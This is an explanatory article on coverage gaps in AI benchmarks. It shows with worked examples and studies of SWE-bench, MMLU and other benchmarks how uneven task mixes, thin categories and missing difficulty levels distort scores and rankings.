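# Coverage gaps in AI benchmarks: how they mislead, how taxonomy-based audits find them, and whether synthetic data can fill them

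## What does a benchmark score claim, and what can it leave out?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each a question or task, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to measure or compare AI systems. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics, each item is a short word problem, and a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the answer on file. The average over all items is the aggregate score, which appears on leaderboards and in product announcements. With n items and a score sᵢ on each, it equals (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, so a model that solves 15 problems out of 20 scores 75%.

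People usually read the score on those 20 problems as information about a much larger range of tasks, called the target domain, most of which the model has never been tested on. The target domain may be narrow (other word problems of the same sort) or broad (mathematical reasoning), and a score of 75% can be read either way. A coverage gap is a part of the target domain for which the benchmark has no items, or too few to support a conclusion.

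### From items to a claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) separates the steps from a score to a claim and examines each. The safest step is generalizing from the benchmark's items to other items from the same source. This works if the model is independent of the test items (for instance, its developers did not train it on them), the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The average over the test items then comes close to the average over the whole population of such items.

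Extrapolation extends the result to other benchmarks for the same task. Conceptualization extends it to the task itself, as when accuracy on ImageNet, whose main challenge is to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, is treated as a measure of image classification in general. This requires evidence that the items represent the task and that the scoring rule reflects success at it. A larger sample is not evidence of either. More items collected the same way will still miss any part of the target domain that the collection procedure never reaches.

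*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a model that does well on questions about legal texts supplied with the questions. One could describe this as general legal reasoning, as answering questions about supplied texts, or as recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item. They lead to different expectations only when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and comparing current authorities.

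How much the missing tasks matter therefore depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss a system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They consider it reasonable to infer that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, since the techniques overlap. They find that the same evidence gives far less support to the claim that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

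### Content validity and the driving test

Educational testing researchers have long had names for this problem. Content validity is how well a test's items sample the domain the testers want to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick treated it as one aspect of a broader judgment about what scores mean. He held that validity is a property of that meaning, not of the test alone, and named two main threats to it. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and omits important parts of the construct, the ability or trait being measured. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores also reflect something else, as when poor readers lose marks on a test of subject knowledge because its wording is dense. Coverage gaps are a form of construct underrepresentation.

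In 2022, Britain's driving test included no night driving. *What the driving test eyesight check might be like in the future* (2022), a blog post from the DVSA, the agency that runs the tests, explained that the law then allowed the eyesight check only in good daylight, so examiners could not hold tests before sunrise or after sunset. Driving in the dark takes some different skills, such as spotting hazards in poor visibility, and one in ten new drivers reported having avoided it since passing. Even if the examiner marks every manoeuvre correctly and the learner would probably pass again the next day, the result does not show how well the learner drives at night. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can return a stable score while systematically covering too little of what they are meant to measure.

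The DVSA proposed to deal with this gap by extending the test to any level of light. Another approach is to require practice before the test, possibly in a range of conditions such as darkness and heavy traffic, so that less depends on what an examiner can see in one drive. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers* (2026) consults on this approach.

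Messick added that relevant tasks are not enough, because the set as a whole should also represent the domain. Designers can weight tasks by what people actually do in the domain or by what sets experts apart from novices, but Messick noted that these usually favour different tasks. The target distribution, meaning the share of weight that each part of the domain should have, therefore depends on the intended use, and the choice can change scores and rankings. Using realistic tasks can also reduce breadth, because they are often long and a test has room for fewer of them.

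Coverage gaps are easy to confuse with three other faults, but a benchmark can have none of those and still omit half of its target domain. Contamination means the model's training data included test items or close relatives of them, so the score overstates the model's ability even on the tasks the benchmark includes. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as errors, or errors as correct. Saturation means the best models all score near the maximum, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. This has happened with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where accuracy has reached about 99.87%.

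### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is an empty category, a kind of task with no items. GLUE's creators offered it, a suite of English tests, as an evaluation of general language understanding. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) observe that its tasks do not explore pragmatics, which covers how speakers mean more than their literal words ("Can you pass the salt?" is a request). Two models could therefore earn the same GLUE score even if one were far better at pragmatics.

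A thin category has some items, but too few for a reliable score of its own. If a model gets seven out of ten items right, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the model could be poor or very good. Even a huge dataset can have thin categories. Raji and colleagues cite location data for the 2011 version of ImageNet, in which 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. The ImageNet challenge's evaluation set has roughly 100 images per class. If it had the same geographical mix, each class would contain about one photograph from China. That would be enough to compute a score for China across all 1,000 classes, but not for any particular class. Scores for particular classes matter because that is where images differ between cultures. For example, an image search in Hindi returns very different pictures of a wedding,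 or of spice, than a search in English.

Whether a category has few test items depends on how finely the domain is divided. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves existing benchmark items relevant to a use the user specifies. The tool retrieved very different numbers of relevant items for closely related variants of one skill, a difference that a single count for the whole skill would hide.

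A benchmark can have many items in a category that are all of similar difficulty. Students take AIME, an American mathematics contest, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a benchmark built from AIME questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, with which language models struggled. An audit that only checked whether the benchmark contained arithmetic would miss this gap. Items can also vary too little in wording. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) therefore divides content validity into which relevant factors a dataset contains and how its examples express them.

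The remaining kind of gap is in the scoring, where the items call for the right work but the scoring rule never checks part of the output. The ImageNet challenge let a model make five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that, for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. Another model, shown a dog sitting in a street, might guess two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all of them plausible, and get no credit. Sorting the items into categories would not reveal this gap, because the four absurd guesses are ignored only at the scoring stage.

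### How benchmark makers choose their items

The best evidence on how such gaps could arise comes from a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each. A second review of 46 of these papers found moderate agreement, with a mean kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the review's percentages are approximate.

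Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves only about 41% of all the benchmarks with a definition that is both stated and widely agreed. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the phenomenon was also a composite of several abilities, which an aggregate score blends together. Without a clear definition of "reasoning" or "harmlessness", nobody can tell which parts of it a benchmark has missed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, concludes more broadly that one cannot tell whether a benchmark succeeds without a clear definition.

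The review also recorded how authors selected their items. Many combined several methods, so the columns below do not add up to 100%.

| Sampling method | How authors pick items | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Define a space of tasks and choose items within it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Filter a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Take what is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
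| Random | Define a space of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Only random sampling meets the textbook conditions for generalization, and it is the rarest of the four. Targeted sampling may still cover the space of tasks better if the designers mapped it well, because they can include tasks that a random draw would seldom pick. With convenience sampling, the benchmark has whatever gaps its source had. Among the benchmarks, 42.6% took data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material, so an omission in one popular dataset can spread to benchmarks built from it. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

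These figures describe how people build benchmarks, but they don't show which tasks a particular benchmark is missing. A benchmark made by convenience sampling might happen to cover its domain well. Checking this requires a coverage audit, which means sorting the benchmark's items into a taxonomy (a structured list of categories) and comparing the result with the target domain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones.

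On coverage, Bean and colleagues recommend that authors state the scope of what they measure, acknowledge what they exclude, and measure sub-components separately. They favour random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the domain into parts and draws from each. They argue that a small, well-designed set can support a stronger claim than a large one, at lower cost. They also want items that probe known weaknesses, such as the same question in several phrasings, which a human exam would rarely include.

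Their worked example is GSM8K, which they judge generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives an example with higher stakes. A model does well on multiple-choice medical exam questions, and people credit it with a doctor's expertise, although passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

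### Can any test set stand for general ability?

Four years before that review, Raji and colleagues were more critical. They compared benchmarks for "general" vision or language to the museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook, which gave their paper its title. Grover visits the museum, which supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. He finds a jumble of rooms, including a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't hold everything either, because any dataset is finite and particular people make it in a particular setting.

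Benchmark makers also do not derive a benchmark's contents from a theory of the ability it is meant to test. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and data format. ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, an English word database that other people had built for another purpose. Success on such a collection shows that a model can do the tasks in it, but does not establish general understanding, and Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not fix this. Claims about benchmark results nevertheless kept growing, and in January 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI".

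The test set's finite size is the weaker part of this argument. A poll of a thousand voters is also finite, but it can estimate the opinion of millions because pollsters know who the voters are and can sample from them. Nobody has a comparable list for "general language understanding", so nobody can sample from it at random or work out what fraction of it a benchmark has missed. Adding more items does not solve this problem.

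When a benchmark fails to measure what its makers intended, the usual reply is to claim less. Salaudeen and colleagues object to the inference that such a benchmark is useless. Olympiad problems may be a poor measure of reasoning and still support narrower claims about mathematics. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how to narrow a claim to fit the evidence. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating an ImageNet error rate as the error rate for image classification in general, but it gives much better support to the claim that one model classifies images better than another.

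Raji and colleagues would accept most of this, since they advise using benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. But they do not think benchmarks can ever support broad claims, and would study broad abilities by other means, such as systematic test suites and analysis of a model's errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka leave open the possibility that benchmarks could support such claims, if someone supplies a theory of the ability and test items that represent the ability as the theory defines it. They concede that decades of research on human cognition have shown how hard this is.

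The museum argument applies to broad claims such as "this model understands language". It does not apply to narrower ones such as "this model writes correct database queries", because someone could list the parts of that domain. A benchmark for the narrower claim can still miss many of those parts, but an auditor with the list can count the missing ones.

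## How does an uneven mix of tasks change scores and rankings?

Suppose the list for database queries has three entries. Lookups read data from one table, joins combine data from several tables, and updates change the stored data. A hypothetical company expects 40% of its queries to be lookups, 30% joins and 30% updates. It is choosing between two models, X and Y, using a benchmark that has 80% lookups, 20% joins and no updates.

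| | Lookups | Joins | Updates | Score on the benchmark | Score on the company's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 80% | 20% | 0% | | |
| Target weight | 40% | 30% | 30% | | |
| Model X | 95 | 50 | 20 | 86 | 59 |
| Model Y | 85 | 70 | 60 | 82 | 73 |

X leads by 4 points on the benchmark, but Y leads by 14 points on the work the company does. Changing only the mix of tasks reverses the ranking.

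### Where the error comes from

In an aggregate score, each category counts in proportion to its number of items. If w is a category's share of the items and p is the model's score in that category, then

aggregate score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

For X this is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 + 0 × 20 = 86. The score for a stated use is the same sum with the target weights, t, in place of the item shares:

target score = t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + t₃p₃

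For X this is 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 59. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, uses this formula to rescore public leaderboards for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the error that the mix causes:

error = (w₁ − t₁)p₁ + (w₂ − t₂)p₂ + (w₃ − t₃)p₃

The benchmark overstates X's score by 38 − 5 − 6 = 27 points and Y's by 34 − 7 − 18 = 9 points. The weight differences (here +0.4, −0.1 and −0.3) always add up to zero, so a model with the same score in every category would have no error, whatever the mix. X has a large error because its scores vary widely across categories and its best category is the one with too many items. Ten times as many items in the same proportions would leave X's error at 27 points.

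If the benchmark had overstated both models by 27 points, the company would still have picked the right one. Rankings change only when the errors differ between models. A model's overall lead is a weighted average of its leads in each category, so a model that leads in every category stays ahead whatever the weights. X's leads over Y are +10, −20 and −40, so some weights favour X and others favour Y.

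Huang also calculates how far the weights must move before a lead disappears. If only lookups and joins count, and joins have a share j of the weight, X's lead is 10(1 − j) − 20j, which reaches zero when j is one third. Moving just over 13 percentage points of weight from lookups to joins would erase X's lead.

### Averaging over items or over categories

Many benchmarks report an item-weighted average, like the 86 and 82 above. Others average the category scores, so every category counts equally. On the two categories that have items, the equal-category average is 72.5 for X and 77.5 for Y. Switching a leaderboard from the first method to the second would therefore reverse the order of these models, even with the same items and test results.

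Neither an average over all items nor an average of category scores is neutral, because the first weights each category by how many items the benchmark's makers happened to collect, and the second depends on how someone drew up the categories. For example, if joins are one of two categories, splitting them into inner joins and outer joins raises their weight in the second average from a half to two thirds, although the items are the same.

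*GEO-Bench* (2026) contains a real reversal of this kind. It compares techniques for raising an item in AI search rankings, using 729 test cases from five datasets, one of which supplies 55% of the cases. The main results weight the five datasets equally. Weighting the cases equally instead raised the score of a technique called RAF from 0.026 to 0.097 and moved it above two rivals. RAF did well on the largest dataset and lost ground on two of the others.

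The weighting of topics can also matter less than the spread of scores suggests. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on MATH, a set of competition-level problems in seven topics. With the paper's best prompting method, GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the problems overall, but 74.3% in prealgebra and only 27.0% in intermediate algebra. Averaging the seven topics equally gives 51.3%, which is 2.6 points lower. The difference was much larger for someone who needed help with precalculus, where GPT-4 scored 33.7%, 20.2 points below its overall score.

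Two other prompting methods in the same experiment tied at 50.3% overall, but their scores differed by subject. The one that used complex worked examples scored higher on algebra (70.8% vs. 67.9%), and the one that used examples from the same topic scored higher on precalculus (31.1% vs. 26.7%).

### When a category is empty

Reweighting can correct an uneven mix only if every category with a target weight also has a score. The company has no scores for updates. Lookups and joins contribute 53 points to X's target score and 55 to Y's, and updates could add anything from 0 to 30. X's target score therefore lies between 53 and 83, and Y's between 55 and 85. Each range is as wide as the target weight of updates, so adding more lookup and join tasks would not narrow it.

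These ranges overlap almost completely, but Y is the better choice unless X scores more than about 7 points higher on updates. The company could write some update queries of its own to measure that difference.

Dropping updates and scaling the other two weights up to 100% gives X about 76 and Y about 79. This ranks the models correctly but puts X's score 17 points too high, because it treats each model as if it handled updates as well as the company's other queries. Huang's procedure is to mark such a comparison as unsupported, or to restrict it to the categories with data and say so. The problem arose with AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-judged runs by four web agents. The Llama-based agent had no runs on one of the four groups of tasks, so Huang could compare all four agents only on the other three groups.

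If the missing weight is small, the bounds can be reassuring. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks that programmers had already solved in real projects. The research organization Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Omitting this 3.2% of the tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 points, for example if a model solves all the other tasks and none of these. It would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by 0.1 points.

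This works only if somebody knows that the category exists and has given it a weight. If the company's list had omitted updates, reweighting would still have produced a single score for each model, with no sign that a category was missing.

### When a category is thin

Suppose the benchmark in the example has 100 items, so 20 are joins and X solved 10 of them. The usual standard error for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 11 points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 22 points, so X's true success rate on joins could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Y solved 14 joins, a rate 20 points higher than X's. If the two models' answers are treated as independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 30 points, so the company cannot be confident that Y is better at joins.

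Reweighting can make a score noisier. X's item-weighted score of 86 has a margin of error of about 6 points. Weighting lookups and joins equally raises that margin to about 11 points, because the 20 joins now carry half the weight. The benchmark would need about 385 joins to reduce the margin on joins alone to 5 points.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula itself is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets all 20 items right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the model could still fail on other items. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range of scores. In simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

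Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian alternative. The Wilson interval runs from about 30% to 70% for a score of 10 out of 20, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. No formula can give a precise estimate for the smallest categories in FrontierMath, a set of about 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Many benchmark reports give no error bars at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed that they were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests.

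SWE-bench Verified has both an uneven mix of tasks and thin categories. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The counts in *SWE-ABS* (2026) range from 231 tasks for Django to two for the plotting library seaborn and one for the web framework Flask. A newer coding benchmark, *SWE-EVO* (2025), takes 26 of its 48 tasks from a single project, although according to the paper, scores are low across projects and the metric does not seem to favour any one of them.

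Huang rescored 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions with equal weight for each project, which moved some scores by as much as 12 points. One of the two submissions tied for first at 79.2% fell to 76.8%, and a different submission took the lead with 78.0%. But the uncertainty intervals for these two rescored results overlap almost entirely, running from about 69% to 83% and from 69% to 85%. Because Flask is one of 12 projects and has only one task, equal weighting makes that task worth 8.3 points, compared with 0.2 in the ordinary average.

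Huang then used the equal-project weights to compare every pair among the original top ten submissions. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the difference was either under 2 points or too uncertain to show which submission was better. Only one pair was clearly sensitive to the change of weights. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

The ordinary average has the same problem, but less severely. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed 173 SWE-bench Verified entries and found 13 at the top that could not be told apart. They also estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high, because the entry that comes first on a noisy test has usually had some luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. When two models are this close, changing the weights may swap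 their ranks, but so may drawing a different sample of 500 tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites another problem with the benchmark, growing contamination, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### How often do rankings change in practice?

Huang applied the same kind of reweighting to five public sets of agent results.

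| Results | Tasks | New weights | Largest change in a score | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing code | Equal by project | 12.0 points | New leader, but most top-ten pairs unresolved |
| DataAgentBench | Answering questions about data | Equal by dataset | 9.2 points | Same leader, with 10 of 28 pairs unresolved |
| AgentRewardBench | Using websites | Equal by benchmark | 5.1 points | No change among four agents |
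| Open Agent | Several agent benchmarks combined | Equal by benchmark | 2.7 points | Same leader |
| tau2-bench | Customer service | Equal by domain | 2.2 points | All six pairs unresolved |

Scores changed on all five, sometimes a lot, but Huang reports a new leader on only one, and the evidence there is too weak to show that the new leader is better. This kind of reweighting cannot show what would happen if a benchmark gained a category it lacked, and in the worked example most of Y's advantage comes from updates.

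In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) found an even more stable ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Hait scored 15 models in three ways: weighting all subjects equally, weighting them by number of questions, and giving 23 scientific and quantitative subjects double weight. The order of the models was the same under all three. The leader, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, fell from 79.7% with equal weights to 77.6% with double weight on the 23 subjects, but stayed about 10 points ahead of the runner-up. It beat the runner-up in every subject, by 0.3 to 31.6 points, so no weighting of those subjects could have reversed the two.

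This is good evidence that modest changes in weighting need not change a ranking when models' scores are far apart and models strong in one subject tend to be strong in others. It is weaker evidence about large changes since, as Hait notes, the three sets of weights are close to one another.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) made a larger change to the mix in *Global MMLU*. Their annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, and marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and North America and Europe for 84.9% of the region labels. The team then ranked 14 models in 42 languages on the marked questions and on the rest. Compared with the rankings on all 2,850 questions, there were an average of 5.7 rank changes per language on the marked questions and 3.4 on the rest.

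The gap between 5.7 and 3.4 probably exaggerates the effect of culture. Questions without cultural content make up 2,058 of the 2,850, so a ranking based on them could hardly differ much from the overall one. The sensitive set has only 792 questions, which makes its ranking noisier. Singh and colleagues partly address this with a smaller version that has 200 questions of each kind per language. They report that rankings still moved more on the sensitive questions.

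Differences in subject matter may also explain some of the rank changes. In the full comparison, the humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions but 23% of the whole sample, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 33% of the whole sample. Some models may have moved up because they are good at history or philosophy, regardless of what they know about any culture. Rank changes on the sensitive questions also varied with model size, with large models moving by only 0.67 positions on average and mid-size ones by about two.

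### Who should choose the weights?

Whether a mix of tasks is right depends on the use. If another company's analysts only read data, and run four lookups for every join, the benchmark's score of 86 for X is accurate for them and X is the better choice.

Hait lists three sources of target weights: usage records, a population that a policy defines, or a mixture that researchers choose for a scientific purpose. Usage records are less objective than they sound because they describe what people ask of the tools they already have. If staff learn that a model handles updates badly, they stop asking for them, and updates disappear from the records. Frequency also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake does. Someone can rerun a bad lookup, but a bad update may corrupt customer accounts, so the company might reasonably give updates more weight than their 30% share of the queries.

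The people harmed by an uneven mix of tasks usually know more about the harm than the benchmark's makers do. In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) argue for benchmarks that better fit the needs of different language communities. The usual practice of translating English tests works against this, because a translation keeps the original mix of questions. A Swahili version of MMLU still has questions about American history and law, and African cultures account for 1.1% of the culture labels in the MMLU sample that Singh and colleagues annotated.

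Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the scores. Otherwise, X's developer could look at the results for lookups and joins, pick any weight below one third for joins, and announce a win. Hait fixed the three MMLU mixtures in advance, and Huang's procedure begins by stating the target.

Choosing the weights early also saves money, since the makers can collect items in the right proportions and avoid relying later on categories with few items. Hait simulated testing that continued until it could identify the better of two models. When the target score weighted subjects by their number of questions, drawing questions in those proportions took a median of 25,485 paired tests, compared with 33,085 when drawing equally from every subject.

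Users who disagree about task weights can still agree on which model ranks first if the same model leads under every proposed mix. A model's lead is a weighted average of its score differences on individual tasks, so a model that leads under each of several mixes also leads under any blend of them, and users need to check only the most extreme proposals. Neither X nor Y leads under both the analysts' mix and the first company's mix, so no single ranking suits both groups.

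A leaderboard can serve both sets of users by publishing a score for each category and the number of items it is based on. The first company could then see that Y solved 14 of the 20 joins and X solved 10, that 20 items are too few to be sure of the difference, and that it would have to test updates itself. Singh and colleagues make a similar recommendation for multilingual tests, which is to report separate scores for culturally sensitive questions and the rest.

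## What happens when a benchmark lacks items of a certain difficulty?

Items of the same kind, whether lookups, joins or updates, can differ in difficulty, and a benchmark can have an uneven mix of difficulties. If nearly all of its joins are easy, two models that do equally well on easy joins will look tied, even if one is far better at hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) work out how to measure this unevenness in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place each item on a scale from 0 (the easiest item in the benchmark) to 1 (the hardest), and treat the benchmark as a distribution of points along that scale.

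Health researchers have checked their tests for such gaps. *Psychometric evaluation of the Disabilities of the Arm, Shoulder and Hand (DASH)*, a study of a questionnaire for patients with a hand condition, treats the absence of gaps as evidence that a test's content is valid. *Item-Level Analysis of a Newly Developed Interactive Nutrition Specific Physical Exam Competency* explains that a test cannot tell apart people whose ability falls inside a gap.

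### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed for educational testing, that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In the one-parameter version, each test-taker (here, each AI model) has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models solved which items.

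For most benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 open models (1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters) 4 to 32 times on each item. For the four agent benchmarks, they used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models. They then rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1.

They prefer this method to a plain failure rate because difficulty should reflect which models fail an item as well as how many. However, if every model makes the same number of attempts and the one-parameter formula makes no allowance for guessing, two items with the same total number of failures get the same difficulty, whichever models failed. The formula therefore ranks items in the same order as failure rates do and changes only the distances between them, which determine the size of a gap.

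### Mismatch and maximum gap

Suppose a benchmark has five items, at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. (This example skips the rescaling, to keep the numbers simple.)

The first measure, mismatch, is the average distance the items would have to move to match a target distribution (the Wasserstein distance). Sun and colleagues use an even spread as their default target, which for five items means 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In order, the items would have to move 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the mismatch is 0.08.

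The second measure is the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the scale with no items. Here it is 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8. The mismatch is fairly low even though half the scale is empty, so a benchmark can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Now suppose training improves a model only at difficulties between 0.35 and 0.75, where its success rate rises from 40% to 90%. Averaged over the whole scale, that is a gain of 20 points. The benchmark score stays the same because no item lies in that range. An equally large gain between 0.05 and 0.45 would have raised the score by 30 points, because three of the five items lie there.

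### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem limits how far mismatch can distort a comparison between two models. Let L be the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. Then

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target| ≤ L × mismatch

The proof pairs each benchmark item with the place it would move to. Moving an item by a distance d changes the lead there by at most L × d, and averaging over all the items gives the bound. If the lead changes by at most 5 points for every 0.1 of difficulty, L is 0.5, and a mismatch of 0.08 can distort the lead by no more than 4 points. A model that is more than 4 points ahead on the target will also be ahead on the benchmark. If two models' relative strengths change quickly with difficulty, L is large and the bound is much weaker.

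The other theorem is about detecting improvement. Suppose a model improves by at least some fixed amount across a continuous range of difficulty. If the range is no wider than the maximum gap, it might fit between two neighbouring items, as 0.35 to 0.75 does. The model's chance of solving each item is then the same as before, and repeating the benchmark would only estimate those unchanged chances more precisely. In the worst case, therefore, no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm.

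A range wider than the maximum gap must contain at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal the change. This guarantee depends on comparing results item by item, because a 50-point gain on one item adds only 0.1 points to the aggregate score of a 500-item benchmark.

The worst case is also rather extreme, because it lets a model's success rate jump from 40% to 90% at a single point on the difficulty scale. If the gain can change by only 5 points per 0.1 of difficulty, as assumed above, an improvement that is zero at 0.3 and 0.8 can reach only 12.5 points halfway between them. Steeper changes would allow a larger hidden gain.

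### Results for 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, logic, instruction-following and agent tasks. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 and eight had a maximum gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was in both groups.

Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer, and small sets tend to have large gaps even when their items are spread at random. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, gives a formula for the expected size of the largest gap. If random points cut a scale of length 1 into m pieces, the longest piece averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)/m. A benchmark with 30 items, one of them at each end of the scale, has 29 pieces, and the longest would average 0.137 even if the other 28 items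 were drawn from a uniform distribution. The last column below applies the formula to each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Maximum gap | Average maximum gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |

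The gaps in AIME24 and AIME26, the 2024 and 2026 editions of the American contest, are about as large as chance would produce. HumanEval's gap is nearly five times as large as expected by chance. MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from the MATH set, falls below the 0.10 threshold, but its largest gap is about four times as large as expected by chance.

Sun and colleagues reply that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect even if it arose by chance. They are right, and this limit matters for AIME24, which developers use to monitor training and whose five largest gaps cover half the difficulty scale. But the cause of a gap affects the remedy. More problems from the same contest would probably shrink a gap that arose by chance, but they might not help if the contest rarely produces problems of that difficulty. Someone then has to write items for the gap, as Sun and colleagues do with a rewriting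 method called BenchFill.

The size of the largest gap is also uncertain. Uncertainty in the difficulty estimates alone gives it a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, depending on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues checked whether this uncertainty could explain the gaps, and found that the typical benchmark's largest gap was still 3.85 times what an even distribution of the same size would give.

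Part of that excess may come from the small number of attempts. On HumanEval, 12 models attempted each item four times, so an item can have between 0 and 48 successes. Items with the same number of successes get the same difficulty, so the 164 items can have at most 49 different difficulty values, and some gaps between those values are inevitable. But HumanEval's largest gap is about eight times the average distance between adjacent values if there were 49, so the small number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain it.

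### Is an even spread the right target?

The right mix of difficulties, like the right mix of tasks, depends on the intended use. A benchmark for an AI tutor that helps struggling pupils, for example, should contain mostly easy problems. Sun and colleagues present an even spread of difficulties as the default when nobody has stated a use.

They support the default with a third theorem. If we know the average difference between two models over the whole scale, but not where on the scale the difference lies, an even spread is the only target guaranteed to preserve that average. Any other target gives some part of the scale less weight than its share of the length, and the difference might be concentrated there.

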